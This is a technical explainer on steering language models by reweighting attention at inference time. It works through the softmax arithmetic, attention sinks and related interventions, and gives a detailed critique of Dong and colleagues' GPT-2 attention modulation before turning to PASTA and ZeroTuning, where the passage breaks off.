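# Steering language models by reweighting attention across layers at inference time

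## How attention moves information, and what reweighting changes

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. To generate text, a program picks one piece, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, attention, sets how much each earlier piece of the text contributes to the next prediction. Attention reweighting changes those contributions while the model runs, without changing its trained parameters. A typical use is to increase the influence of an instruction at the top of a long prompt when it has too little effect on the answer.

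### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. For each token in the input, the model keeps a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The hidden state starts as an embedding, a vector the model learned for that token during training, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward network (usually called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) that processes each position separately.

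Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes a vector and adds it on:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{n} a^{(\ell,n)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a^{(\ell,n)}$ is the contribution of head $n$ in that layer, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of the MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a learned matrix converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

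Attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that mixes information between tokens, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* The MLPs process each token separately, so an instruction can affect a later word only through attention heads. Even a model that is small by present standards has many heads to choose from. The version of GPT-2 that Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) reweighted in *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation* has 36 layers of 20 heads, or 720 in all.

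### What one head computes

A head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what a position is looking for, the key for what a token offers as a match, and the value for what the token hands over if it does match. For the token at position $i$ and an earlier token $j$ (or $i$ itself), the head computes

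$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{t \le i} e^{s_{it}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is large when the query and the key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in the key vector, keeps scores in a usable range. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the components of both vectors are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and very large scores would push the softmax toward putting nearly all the weight on one position. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which produces positive attention weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sums stop at $i$ because the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights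 zero.

The head's output $o_i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares. A last learned matrix maps it back to the size of the hidden state, and the result is the $a^{(\ell,n)}$ of the earlier sum. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole computation for all positions at once, with queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

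Elhage and colleagues point out that this formula has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which tokens a head moves information from, and the values and output matrix determine what information it moves. Reweighting intervenes only in the first part.

During generation, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache and reuses them instead of recomputing them for every new token. The attention weights must be computed at each step because each new token brings a new query, and so new scores. Any change to the weights therefore has to be made again at every step.

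### Raising the share of a span

Suppose the aim is to raise the influence of one stretch of the input, the steered span $S$. The sum of the attention weights that fall on it, seen from a given position in a given head, is its attention mass:

$$\pi = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

One way to raise it is a logit bias: add a number $B$ to the score of every token in the span before the softmax. (Scores at that stage also go by the name of logits.) Since $e^{s+B} = e^B e^s$, each of those tokens now enters the softmax multiplied by $M = e^B$, and the tokens outside enter as before. The other way is to let the softmax finish, multiply the span's weights by $M$, and divide all the weights by their new sum so that they add up to 1 again. That new sum is $M\pi$ from the span plus $1-\pi$ from everything else. Both routes end at the same weights:

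$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{M\alpha_{ij}}{M\pi + 1 - \pi} \;\text{ inside the span}, \qquad \alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{M\pi + 1 - \pi} \;\text{ outside it}$$

So methods that look different can be equivalent. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats two published families of attention steering, one additive and one multiplicative, as interchangeable with $B = \log M$. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity to put several rules into a common form. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because it cancels in the softmax normalization, so raising a span's scores by $B$ is identical to lowering all the other scores by $B$.

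Adding up the new weights inside the span gives the new attention mass:

$$\pi' = \frac{M\pi}{M\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

If a span holds a tenth of the attention, $\pi = 0.10$, multiplying its weights by $M = 5$ (a bias of about 1.61) raises its share to $\pi' = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36$. The share grows 3.6-fold rather than fivefold because renormalisation divides every weight by 1.4. This division also reduces the weight of each token outside the span by about 29% (1/1.4 = 0.71).

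The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds, where $\pi'/(1-\pi')$ is $M$ times $\pi/(1-\pi)$. The same multiplier can change $\pi$ by very different amounts, depending on the head's initial $\pi$.

| Attention mass before | M = 2 (B ≈ 0.69) | M = 5 (B ≈ 1.61) | M = 20 (B ≈ 3.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

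Before any bias is applied, heads give the same tokens very different amounts of attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Don't Lose Focus* that, in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention mass. An instruction may be among those tokens in one head and get almost no attention in another. A small bias then changes the first head's attention a good deal and the second's hardly at all. Guardieiro and colleagues give this as their reason for applying the same bias everywhere instead of picking heads.

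The table also shows that the rest of the input loses whatever attention the span gains, because the weights sum to 1. At $M = 20$, a span that began with 10% of the attention leaves 31% for the question, the documents and the text written so far, which together had 90% before. If $M$ is large enough, the model follows the instruction but neglects the material it was supposed to apply it to, a failure called over-focus.

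Attention sinks complicate the arithmetic because many heads put most of their attention on them. A sink is a token that carries little content, usually the first in the sequence. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the sink. They argue that sinks are useful because a head with nothing to contribute can put its attention on a token with a small value vector and so add almost nothing. This account may be incomplete, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work in which the sink does carry structured, global information that shapes the output.

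The effect of reweighting depends heavily on whether the reweighted span includes the attention sink. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the first token, which is the sink, 0.05 on the words of an instruction and 0.15 on the rest of the input. Applying a multiplier of $M = 5$ to the instruction alone raises its share to 0.21. Most of that increase comes from the sink, which falls to 0.67, while the rest of the input falls only to 0.125. If the span also includes the sink, the instruction's share rises only to 0.057, and the main effect is to cut attention to the rest of the input to 0.034. A reported attention mass therefore means little unless the report states whether it includes the first token.

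### Remixing, and two other ways to intervene

Reweighting can't put anything into a head that was not there already, and the formula makes this exact. Within the span, all weights have changed by the same factor, so their proportions to one another are as before; the same holds outside. Write $\bar v_S$ for the weighted average of the values inside the span and $\bar v_R$ for the average of the remainder. The head's output before and after is

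$$o = \pi\,\bar v_S + (1-\pi)\,\bar v_R, \qquad o' = \pi'\,\bar v_S + (1-\pi')\,\bar v_R$$

and the difference is $(\pi'-\pi)(\bar v_S - \bar v_R)$. However large $M$ gets, the output only slides along the straight line between two vectors that the model had computed anyway. If the span has nothing distinctive to contribute in that head, the difference is close to zero and the intervention does nothing.

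Reweighting attention over tokens can only change the mix of information that the context and the model's parameters already supply. If the prompt never asks for an answer in French, there is no such instruction to boost. The parameters contribute because a token's value vector holds what the model has learned about the token as well as the token's identity, so boosting "French" also boosts what the model associates with the word. Reweighting can still do harm, because later layers work on the altered hidden states, and a strong boost can produce combinations that no ordinary prompt would.

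Two other interventions often appear in the same experiments as attention reweighting. The three are easy to confuse because none of them changes the trained parameters and two of them act on attention heads.

Scaling a head multiplies its whole output by one number. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, replace $a^{(\ell,n)}$ with $s\,a^{(\ell,n)}$ in the hidden-state sum for a chosen set of heads. Setting $s$ above 1 amplifies the heads, and setting it below 1 weakens them. The head still distributes its attention as before, so amplifying it strengthens the contributions of both an instruction and the text that competes with it. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried weakening selected heads in two small models to change traits such as the readiness to admit uncertainty, but none of five variants produced a clean gain. That result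 counts against this way of scaling heads in models of that size, but it is not evidence about reweighting.

Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden state. In the standard form, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) sets out, $h$ becomes $h + \lambda v$, where $v$ is a direction that represents some behaviour and $\lambda$ is the strength. A common way to compute $v$, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls Contrastive Activation Addition, is to run the model on pairs of contrasting examples, record the hidden states at one layer, and average the differences. Because the vector comes from other texts, it can add something that the current prompt lacks. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove a version of this for a single head with the surrounding hidden states held fixed. Under a mild condition on the head's matrices, adding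 the right vector to one existing token gives exactly the output that the head would have produced if the prompt had contained an extra token. The added vector changes both the token's key, which affects how much attention the token gets, and its value, which is what the token contributes, while reweighting can change only how much attention the token gets.

The boundary between activation steering and attention reweighting is not always clear. Luo and colleagues study steering that adds a vector only to a head's queries. This is formally activation steering, but within that head it acts entirely through the attention weights, shifting each token's score by an amount that depends on the token's key. In contrast, adding a vector to the hidden state changes the queries, keys, values and MLP outputs.

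### Why the effect on the text is hard to predict

The formulas above describe one head, given its inputs. Changing a layer's attention changes its contribution to the hidden state, and every later layer computes its queries, keys, values and MLP output from that altered sum. If the next layer is reweighted too, the $\pi$ in its formula is no longer the one from the unmodified model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that because contributions add up, the output of any component can influence any component downstream, including ones many layers away. The model then picks a token and adds it to the input, so the next step starts from a different text.

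Small changes don't always accumulate in proportion, because later layers sometimes cancel them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from unrelated prompts, and saw a later attention layer take over part of the lost function. In their example, disabling layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. They distinguish a component's direct effect, which runs straight from its output to the final scores, from its total effect, which also includes how later components respond. The two agreed poorly in all but the late layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation after disabling single heads, though a small loss remained.

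Something similar happens to added vectors. In *Stories in Space*, a 2026 study of how models track the mood and genre of a story, the effect of steering one layer disappeared within a few layers and did not change behaviour. Steering eight consecutive layers carried the effect through to the output. This suggests that steering a range of layers may work where steering a single layer fails, although the experiment added vectors rather than reweighting attention. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found the opposite pattern, which it attributes to later blocks amplifying an early change. It steered the sentiment of text from a diffusion language model, a type that does not write strictly one token after another, at different three-layer windows. Steering layers 5 to 7 moved the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 for layers 9 to 11.

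The formula doesn't show which layers to reweight or how strongly, so people try out settings and keep what works. With hundreds of heads and many values of $M$ to choose from, some setting will look good on any given set of examples by luck. The usual protection is to choose settings on one set of examples, the validation set, and report results on a separate test set. Sadasivan gives an example of how far a score can fall on new data. A small classifier, built to detect correct answers from a model's hidden state, scored 0.683 in cross-validation, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.516 on fresh prompts of the same kind.

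## A complete case: reweighting a range of layers in GPT-2

In August 2021 Dong and colleagues published attention modulation, a way to improve a language model's writing by adding a term to its attention scores during generation. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters and the 36 layers of 20 heads mentioned above. For each of three writing tasks, they first fine-tuned the model on examples of that task for four epochs (passes through the examples) and kept the version that did best on the validation set. They then generated text from that version with and without the added term. By "without retraining", they therefore mean that the method needs no training beyond this fine-tuning. The closest they came to using an untuned model was fine-tuning one on ten examples.

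### Repeated sentences and missing words

They set out to fix neural text degeneration, in which a model's output is repetitive, bland, self-contradictory or at odds with common sense. They measured two forms of it that a program can count.

To test for repetition, they used ROCStories, a collection of about 50,000 short everyday stories that Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) introduced in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*. The model received five sentences and wrote five more by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Exact repeats made up 35.4% of the consecutive sentences it wrote. In one example, given a prompt about a traveller who catches malaria on a Thai island, the model wrote "He was so sick that he couldn't go to the hospital" five times.

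The set-up may explain part of that rate. Every ROCStories story is five sentences long, so a five-sentence prompt makes the model continue a story that has already ended. But the malaria prompt has only two sentences, so unfinished stories can also set off loops.

Dong and colleagues then looked at where the model's attention went. For a generated sentence $g$ and a prompt sentence $p$, they averaged the attention weights from every token of $g$ to every token of $p$, and averaged the result over all 720 heads:

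$$\bar\alpha_{g,p} = \frac{1}{720}\sum_{\text{heads}}\;\frac{1}{|g|\,|p|}\sum_{i\in g}\sum_{j\in p}\alpha_{ij}$$

This is a mean weight per token, so it is much smaller than the total attention on the sentence. These averages changed far less from one generated sentence to the next when the new sentence repeated the old one.

The other measurable fault was leaving out required words. In the *CommonGen* task (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), the input is a handful of everyday concepts, such as "use, tool, piece, metal", and the model must write one plausible sentence that contains them all, in any inflected form. The fine-tuned GPT-2 used 4,515 of the 5,988 concepts in the test prompts, about 75%. For this task, Dong and colleagues recorded the largest attention weight that any token of the sentence gave to each concept in each head, then averaged over heads. The average was 0.434 for concepts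 that appeared in the sentence and 0.376 for those left out.

### Which way the cause runs

Neither comparison shows that poor attention causes the fault, and Dong and colleagues claim only an association. With repeated sentences, the repetition could easily be causing the attention pattern instead. When a model repeats the same words, its hidden states are similar each time, so it computes similar queries and attention weights. Attention would therefore hardly change from one repeat to the next, whatever had started the loop.

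The concept comparison has a similar problem. It measures attention over the whole generated sentence, including when the model writes the concept's word. If some heads put a heavy weight on a prompt word while the model copies it, covered concepts will have the higher maximum even if both groups received equal attention until then. A cleaner test would stop measuring just before the word appears, but Dong and colleagues don't report one.

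Attention weights are also a doubtful guide to which parts of the input matter. In *Controlling the Focus of Pretrained Language Generation Models*, Ji, Glass and colleagues (2022) compared them with sentences that people had marked. For dialogues, people marked one to three input sentences and then wrote a reply that drew on them. For news articles, they read a finished summary and marked two to five sentences relevant to it. The sentence with the most attention was one of the marked ones in 29% of the dialogues and 40% of the news articles. The sentence that hurt the model's prediction most when blanked out was a marked one in 62% of the dialogues and 64% of the articles. Human marks don't directly measure what the model used, but the gap between the two methods is large.

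Later studies make it less likely that repetition has a single cause in the attention pattern. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, fed the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences to Pythia, a family of open language models, and greedy decoding fell into a loop in 82% of cases. The probability of the next token in the loop rose with each cycle, so repetition reinforces itself once it has begun. They then made the model produce the same loops with prompts that already contained the repeated phrase twice. The output was identical, but the heads that supported it were partly different. In loops that arose from ordinary text, most heads contributed a little.

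An intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but a loop may break for many reasons. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, a 2025 study, switched off induction heads, which look back for an earlier occurrence of the current text and promote whatever followed it. This reduced repetition, but switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat. A drop in repetition after reweighting therefore only weakly supports the theory behind the particular rule unless an arbitrary rule of similar strength reduces repetition less, and Dong and colleagues report no such control.

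### The term added to the scores

Attention modulation puts one extra term, $f$, inside the softmax:

$$\alpha^{t}_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + f_{ij}\right)$$

The superscript $t$ marks the generation step. In the terms used above, $f$ is a logit bias, except that it can differ between tokens and change as the text grows. It may depend on the words written so far or on the attention weights at the previous step. Dong and colleagues applied it to every head in a run of consecutive layers chosen using validation data. They wrote $f$ by hand for each task and left learning better functions to future work.

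The rule for stories rests on an observation about distance. When GPT-2 begins a new sentence, most of its attention to the prompt goes to the latest sentence, above all in the early and middle layers. Dong and colleagues wanted the model to consider all the earlier sentences about equally, so they made the bias large where attention had been small:

$$f_{ij} = \frac{1}{\alpha^{t-1}_{g_i,\,p_j}}$$

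The denominator is the sentence-level attention at the previous step. They expected this to make attention change more between sentences too, because the balance shifts each time a new sentence is added.

Dong and colleagues used the same formula for αNLG, a dataset in which the model reads two observations and writes a sentence that could explain what happened between them. The explanation has to fit both observations. For example, if school started today and the narrator hates school, a good answer might be that a teacher made fun of the narrator. They suspected that the model relied too heavily on one observation, and they intended balancing to correct this.

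For CommonGen the rule depends only on what the model has already written. With $m$ concepts in the prompt, every token of concept $c_k$ gets

$$f_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/m & \text{if } c_k \text{ already appears in the output} \\ 1 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

CommonGen's test prompts contain 4.04 concepts on average, so $m = 4$ is the typical case. Tokens of a missing concept get a bias of 1, and tokens of a used one get 0.25. The missing concept therefore gains a factor of $e^{1-0.25} = e^{0.75}$, about 2.1, relative to the used one. More concepts would not make the rule much stronger, since the factor cannot exceed $e$, about 2.72.

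Suppose that each of the four concepts holds 5% of a head's attention, the rest of the context holds 80%, and the model has used one concept so far. The formula covers only concept tokens, so we take the bias elsewhere to be zero. After the softmax, each missing concept has 10.7% of the attention, while the used concept stays at about 5%. The rest of the context, which includes the words of the unfinished sentence, falls from 80% to 63%. The rule's effect is moderate, and it weakens as the model uses more of the concepts. Once the sentence contains all four, they hold 24% of the attention between them, compared with 20% in the unmodified head.

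### The balancing rule taken literally

The rule $f = 1/\alpha$ can produce a large bias, though it looks just as mild. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57% of attention in the smallest GPT-2 model went to the first token on average. If the same holds for a prompt of five sentences with ten tokens each, the other 49 tokens share 0.43, or about 0.0088 each, and the rule gives a bias of 1/0.0088, or about 114.

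These large biases don't cancel out, because they differ between sentences. If the tokens of one sentence average 0.0125 and those of another 0.008, a ratio of less than 1.6 to 1, their biases are 80 and 125. The second sentence then gains on the first by a factor of $e^{45}$, about $3 \times 10^{19}$. Nearly all the attention would jump to the sentence that had the least. At the next step, the sentences that lost attention would have the largest biases, and it would jump again.

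The first sentence would get the smallest bias, only 15, because it contains the attention sink, which would raise its average weight to about 0.065. Yet Dong and colleagues say that their rule favours early sentences. They may have left the first token out of their averages or placed another token before the prompt, but they mention neither.

They state no normalisation, scaling factor or upper limit for this $f$. The one normalised quantity in the paper that looks relevant is in a figure caption, where they turn the attention on the two αNLG observations into ratios for display. The printed outputs are fluent English, so it is unlikely that the model ran with biases like those above. Two repairs suggest themselves:

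| Reading of the rule | Observation A | Observation B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention before | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Add 1/share to the scores | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Multiply the weights by 1/share | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding the inverse of a share gives biases of a usable size, but it overshoots and reverses the imbalance. Multiplying by the inverse, which is the same as adding $-\log \alpha$, balances the two exactly.

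Multiplying the unnormalised weights by $f$ would also suit the concept rule. A used concept would keep a quarter of its weight and a missing one would keep all of it, which agrees with Dong and colleagues' remark that their rule reduces attention to concepts already in the output. A missing concept would then be favoured by a factor of 4 rather than 2.1. But their equation adds $f$ to the scores, and they describe it as an added signal. Anyone who rebuilds the method from the published formulas has to choose between these readings and may not get the published results.

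### Stories: half as many repeats

With modulation, the share of exact repeats fell from 35.4% to 17.5%. The number of distinct tokens in the five new sentences, counted over the whole test set, rose from about 17,000 to 22,700. The share of generated tokens that also occur in the prompt rose from 50.5% to 55.8%, which Dong and colleagues count as a gain in relevance.

Three annotators also rated the continuations. They found the modulated text more fluent, more interesting, newer and less repetitive, and the difference generally grew with the length of the continuation. The annotators did not agree very well. Raw agreement ranged from 84.6% on fluency to 59.9% on repetition, the quality that matters most here. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement), averaged 0.229 across the five qualities.

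The automatic count also misses near-repeats, because it counts a repeat only when two sentences match character for character. In a printed example about a nervous flyer, the modulated story closes with two sentences that both end in "she never flew again" and differ only in a few words before that, so they count as different. Exact repeats did fall by half, but some of them may have become near-repeats.

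All the story results come from greedy decoding, which is especially prone to loops. Sampling, which picks the next token at random from among the likely ones, is a common remedy that also needs no training. Dong and colleagues point out that one can combine modulation with any decoding method, and they prefer deterministic decoding because it shows the model's own probabilities more directly. That is a fair reason, but the results don't show how much modulation would help someone who already samples.

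### Explanations: flat scores, but a preference among judges

On αNLG, the automatic scores, which measure how much generated explanations overlap with human-written references, hardly changed. BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of one to four words, went from 13.51 to 13.52, ROUGE-L fell from 18.29 to 18.01, and METEOR stayed at 13.18. CIDEr rose slightly, from 47.69 to 48.20.

Judges who compared 100 pairs of explanations did favor the modulated ones, preferring them in 33% of pairs and the unmodified ones in 14%. They accepted both in 10%, rejected both in 32%, and could not agree on the remaining 11%. Kappa was 0.439, much higher than for the stories. Chance would produce a split this uneven in the 47 pairs with a winner less than 1% of the time, so the preference is probably real. Overlap scores can easily miss it because an explanation can be plausible without resembling any reference.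 But the judges rejected both explanations in nearly a third of pairs, so balancing the two observations left much of the task unsolved.

### Required concepts: a gain that shrinks with training

Coverage, the percentage of required concepts that appear in the output, rose by 2.7 points in the fully fine-tuned model with greedy decoding. The gain was larger when the model had seen fewer examples of the task:

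| Fine-tuning examples | Unmodified | Modulated | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.1% | 36.6% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 62.3% | 69.3% | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 73.4% | 78.7% | 5.4 |
| All (about 39,000) | 76.5% | 79.2% | 2.7 |

With modulation, the model trained on 10,000 examples covered more concepts than the unmodified model trained on the full training set. This fits the idea that the rule keeps the model attending to words it hasn't used yet, which fine-tuning would otherwise have to teach. With ten training examples, the text was still poor, and modulation lowered BLEU-4 slightly, from 3.63 to 3.48, though it raised the other scores.

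Reweighting brought similar gains with beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences and returns the most probable. With 20 candidates, reweighting raised coverage from 79.6% to 81.9%. Human judges of 200 samples also scored the sentences generated with reweighting higher, at 89.6 against 85.1 for fluency and 52.7 against 44.8 overall. Their raw agreement ranged from 67.5% to 77.9%.

How much a gain of two or three points is worth depends on the baseline. In *NeuroLogic Decoding*, Lu, West and colleagues (2020), three of whom also co-wrote the modulation study, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on CommonGen too. Their unmodified model covered 80.3% of concepts with greedy decoding, more than the 79.2% that Dong and colleagues reached with modulation. The two unmodified models differ by 3.8 points, more than the 2.7 points gained from modulation, presumably because of details such as the prompt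 format. Dong and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, with no spread over several fine-tuning runs, so readers can't tell from the paper how stable the gain is.

Lu and colleagues also had a much stronger remedy. Their method changes the search for the output, not the attention, by favouring candidate sentences that satisfy the stated requirements. Coverage rose from 82.2% with ordinary beam search to 97.7%, and overlap scores also rose. Dong and colleagues used the human evaluation procedure from that work but did not include the method in their comparison. Constrained search is a much better tool for a requirement as explicit as "use these four words". Attention modulation makes more sense when no program can check the requirement, such as when an explanation must be plausible.

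### A fixed bias in two other models

A year later, Ji and colleagues used a technique close to attention modulation as a baseline for their own method, citing the 2021 work as similar. They used encoder-decoder models, in which one stack of layers processes the input and a second stack generates the output while attending to the first stack's final hidden states. To make the model focus on sentences that a person had highlighted, they added one constant to those sentences' attention scores in every head through which the second stack attends to the input. They tuned the constant on human-annotated validation data.

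The bias clearly helped in dialogue. ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with a human-written reply for the same highlights, rose from 17.0 to 21.1. On news summaries, ROUGE-1 rose only from 43.5 to 44.0, and ROUGE-2, which measures word-pair overlap, fell from 21.0 to 20.6. The summaries stayed close to those of the unmodified model, and larger constants made the results worse. Ji and colleagues also applied small trained vectors to the hidden states of the reading stack. These did about as well as the bias in dialogue and better on summaries, with a ROUGE-1 of 45.9.

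Their explanation is that the summarisation model has six reading layers rather than two. They argue that by the last of those layers, each token's hidden state contains so much information from neighbouring tokens that attending to a sentence's tokens no longer means attending to that sentence in particular. If they are right, the later layers of GPT-2 should have the same difficulty, because their hidden states have also been mixed many times. But the two models also differ in size, training and task, so the comparison can't show whether depth is the cause.

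### Attention weights and the order of words

The most direct sign that the weights control the output is a small demonstration in the appendix of the 2021 paper. CommonGen lists its concepts in random order, and the model has to find an order that makes a sensible sentence. Dong and colleagues gave "field", "stand" and "look" different starting weights in the reweighting function. In all three examples, the model used the concepts in order of weight, from largest to smallest. With weights of 1, 3 and 2, it wrote "A man stands looking at a sign in a field." With 1, 2 and 3, the order was look, stand, field, and with 2, 3 and 1, it was stand, field, look.

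Only the weights differed between these runs, so they caused the differences in output. The paper prints three sentences for one set of words and gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

Dong and colleagues turned it into a method. For a prompt with $k$ concepts, they generated one sentence for each of the $k!$ possible orders of the weights (24 for four concepts) and kept the one that covered the most concepts. Coverage rose to 91.9%, from 81.9% with ordinary modulation and 79.6% with none. They credit the improvement to enforcing an order, but much of it could equally come from making 24 attempts and selecting the winner by coverage, the same measure they report. SPICE, which scores matching content and was not used directly in the selection, also rose, from 23.9 to 28.2, but a sentence that includes more of the required concepts would tend to score higher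 on it anyway. Separating the two explanations would require giving the unmodified model a similar number of attempts and the same selection rule, for instance by choosing among the 20 candidates that its beam search already keeps.

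## Choosing the rule that shifts attention

Dong and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each writing task. Later methods mostly use one rule for every task and let the user choose which text to emphasise and how far to raise its share of attention.

### Which text to emphasise

The most flexible option is to let the user mark the span. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this with PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach), where the user puts markers such as asterisks around the important part of a prompt. The span can have gaps, and it doesn't have to be an instruction. When the prompt asked for an answer in JSON, they marked the final instruction. When it gave a biography and asked for the person's occupation, they marked the first sentence, which usually states it.

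Marking a span sometimes takes knowledge that a user wouldn't have. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, tested their method, SpotLight, on questions with ten paragraphs each, most of them distractions. They emphasised the two supporting facts, which the dataset identifies, but someone with a real question would rarely know where those were. For another dataset, where the instructions were mixed in with the task, they had a second language model rewrite each prompt to list the instructions at the end, and they emphasised the list.

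Where the span starts and ends also matters. One of their prompts tells the model to refuse questions on certain topics and to answer all others as usual, and their span covers both instructions. If the span ended after the first, it would strengthen the instruction to refuse but not the instruction to answer other questions.

A simpler option is to emphasise the whole system prompt, the text that a developer puts before a conversation to set the model's behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) chose this option in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* because the system prompt's share of attention falls as a conversation goes on. The software already tracks where the system prompt ends, so nobody has to mark the span. The drawback is that all the rules below multiply every weight in the span by the same factor, so a head that gives the greeting in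 a system prompt four times as much attention as the safety rule still does so after the boost.

### No span at all

Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroTuning*, avoid the choice by changing attention to the first token only. In many models, this token is a marker for the start of the text, the same in every prompt, and it usually serves as the attention sink. They multiply its weight $a_0$ by a factor $\gamma$ and renormalise, so that the first token and every other token $j$ end up with

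$$a_0' = \frac{\gamma a_0}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0}, \qquad a_j' = \frac{a_j}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0}$$

In a head with 0.80 of its attention on the first token, $\gamma = 0.5$ raises the total for all the other tokens from 0.20 to 0.33, and $\gamma = 2$ lowers it to 0.11. In a head with only 0.05 on the first token, $\gamma = 2$ lowers that total only from 0.95 to about 0.90. ZeroTuning therefore acts mainly on heads with a strong sink.

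Han and colleagues describe a $\gamma$ below 1 as sharpening attention among the remaining tokens and a $\gamma$ above 1 as flattening it. That is true of the absolute gaps between the weights, but their proportions stay the same. If the sink has a small value vector, as Barbero and colleagues argue, the main effect is probably on the size of the head's whole output, which grows when the sink gets less attention and shrinks when it gets more. ZeroTuning would then be close to scaling the head's output by a factor that varies from position to position.

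Whether $\gamma$ should be above or below 1 depends on the task. Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative improved with $\gamma$ above 1, while logic puzzles and yes-or-no questions about a passage improved with $\gamma$ below 1. The method therefore needs tuning, and Han and colleagues used 500 labelled validation examples to do it. They raised the first token's weight in each head separately and sorted the heads by whether accuracy went up. They then searched for the best $\gamma$ for the larger of the two groups and left the other heads unchanged.

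In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 71.4% on seven classification datasets and from 58.8% to 61.5% on seven multiple-choice datasets. The score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, rose from 7.80 to 7.97. Auto-PASTA, a variant of PASTA in which a language model picks the span, reached 63.7% on classification and 60.2% on multiple choice.

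Much of the classification gain depends on the choice of heads. With a tuned $\gamma$ in every head, the average was 64.6%, and with an untuned $\gamma$ of 0.6 it fell to 56.8%, below the unmodified model. Part of the gain seems to come from correcting answers in the wrong format. Another model, Qwen-2-7B, rose from 13% to 54.4% on a dataset with two possible answers, where random guessing would score about 50%. Han and colleagues note that models sometimes answered "neutral" when the only options were "positive" and "negative", and that ZeroTuning made this rarer. On the same sentiment task, ZeroTuning corrected over 80% of the mistakes made with confidence below 0.5, but almost none of the high-confidence mistakes.

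They also tried tuning without labels, by choosing the setting with the lowest average entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. On five datasets, this raised the average from 59.0% to 67.0%, while tuning with labels raised it to 67.5%. They measured entropy on the test questions, so a user would need a batch of real inputs before choosing a setting.

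ZeroTuning can make a model more accurate at a task, but it cannot favour one instruction over the surrounding text. Doing so requires specifying the span of text that contains the instruction and a rule for boosting attention to that span.

### Fixed rules: PASTA and InstABoost

PASTA multiplies the weight of every token outside the span by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then divides all the weights by their new sum. (This $\alpha$ is a setting, unlike the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$.) A span with attention mass $\pi$ ends up with

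$$\pi' = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

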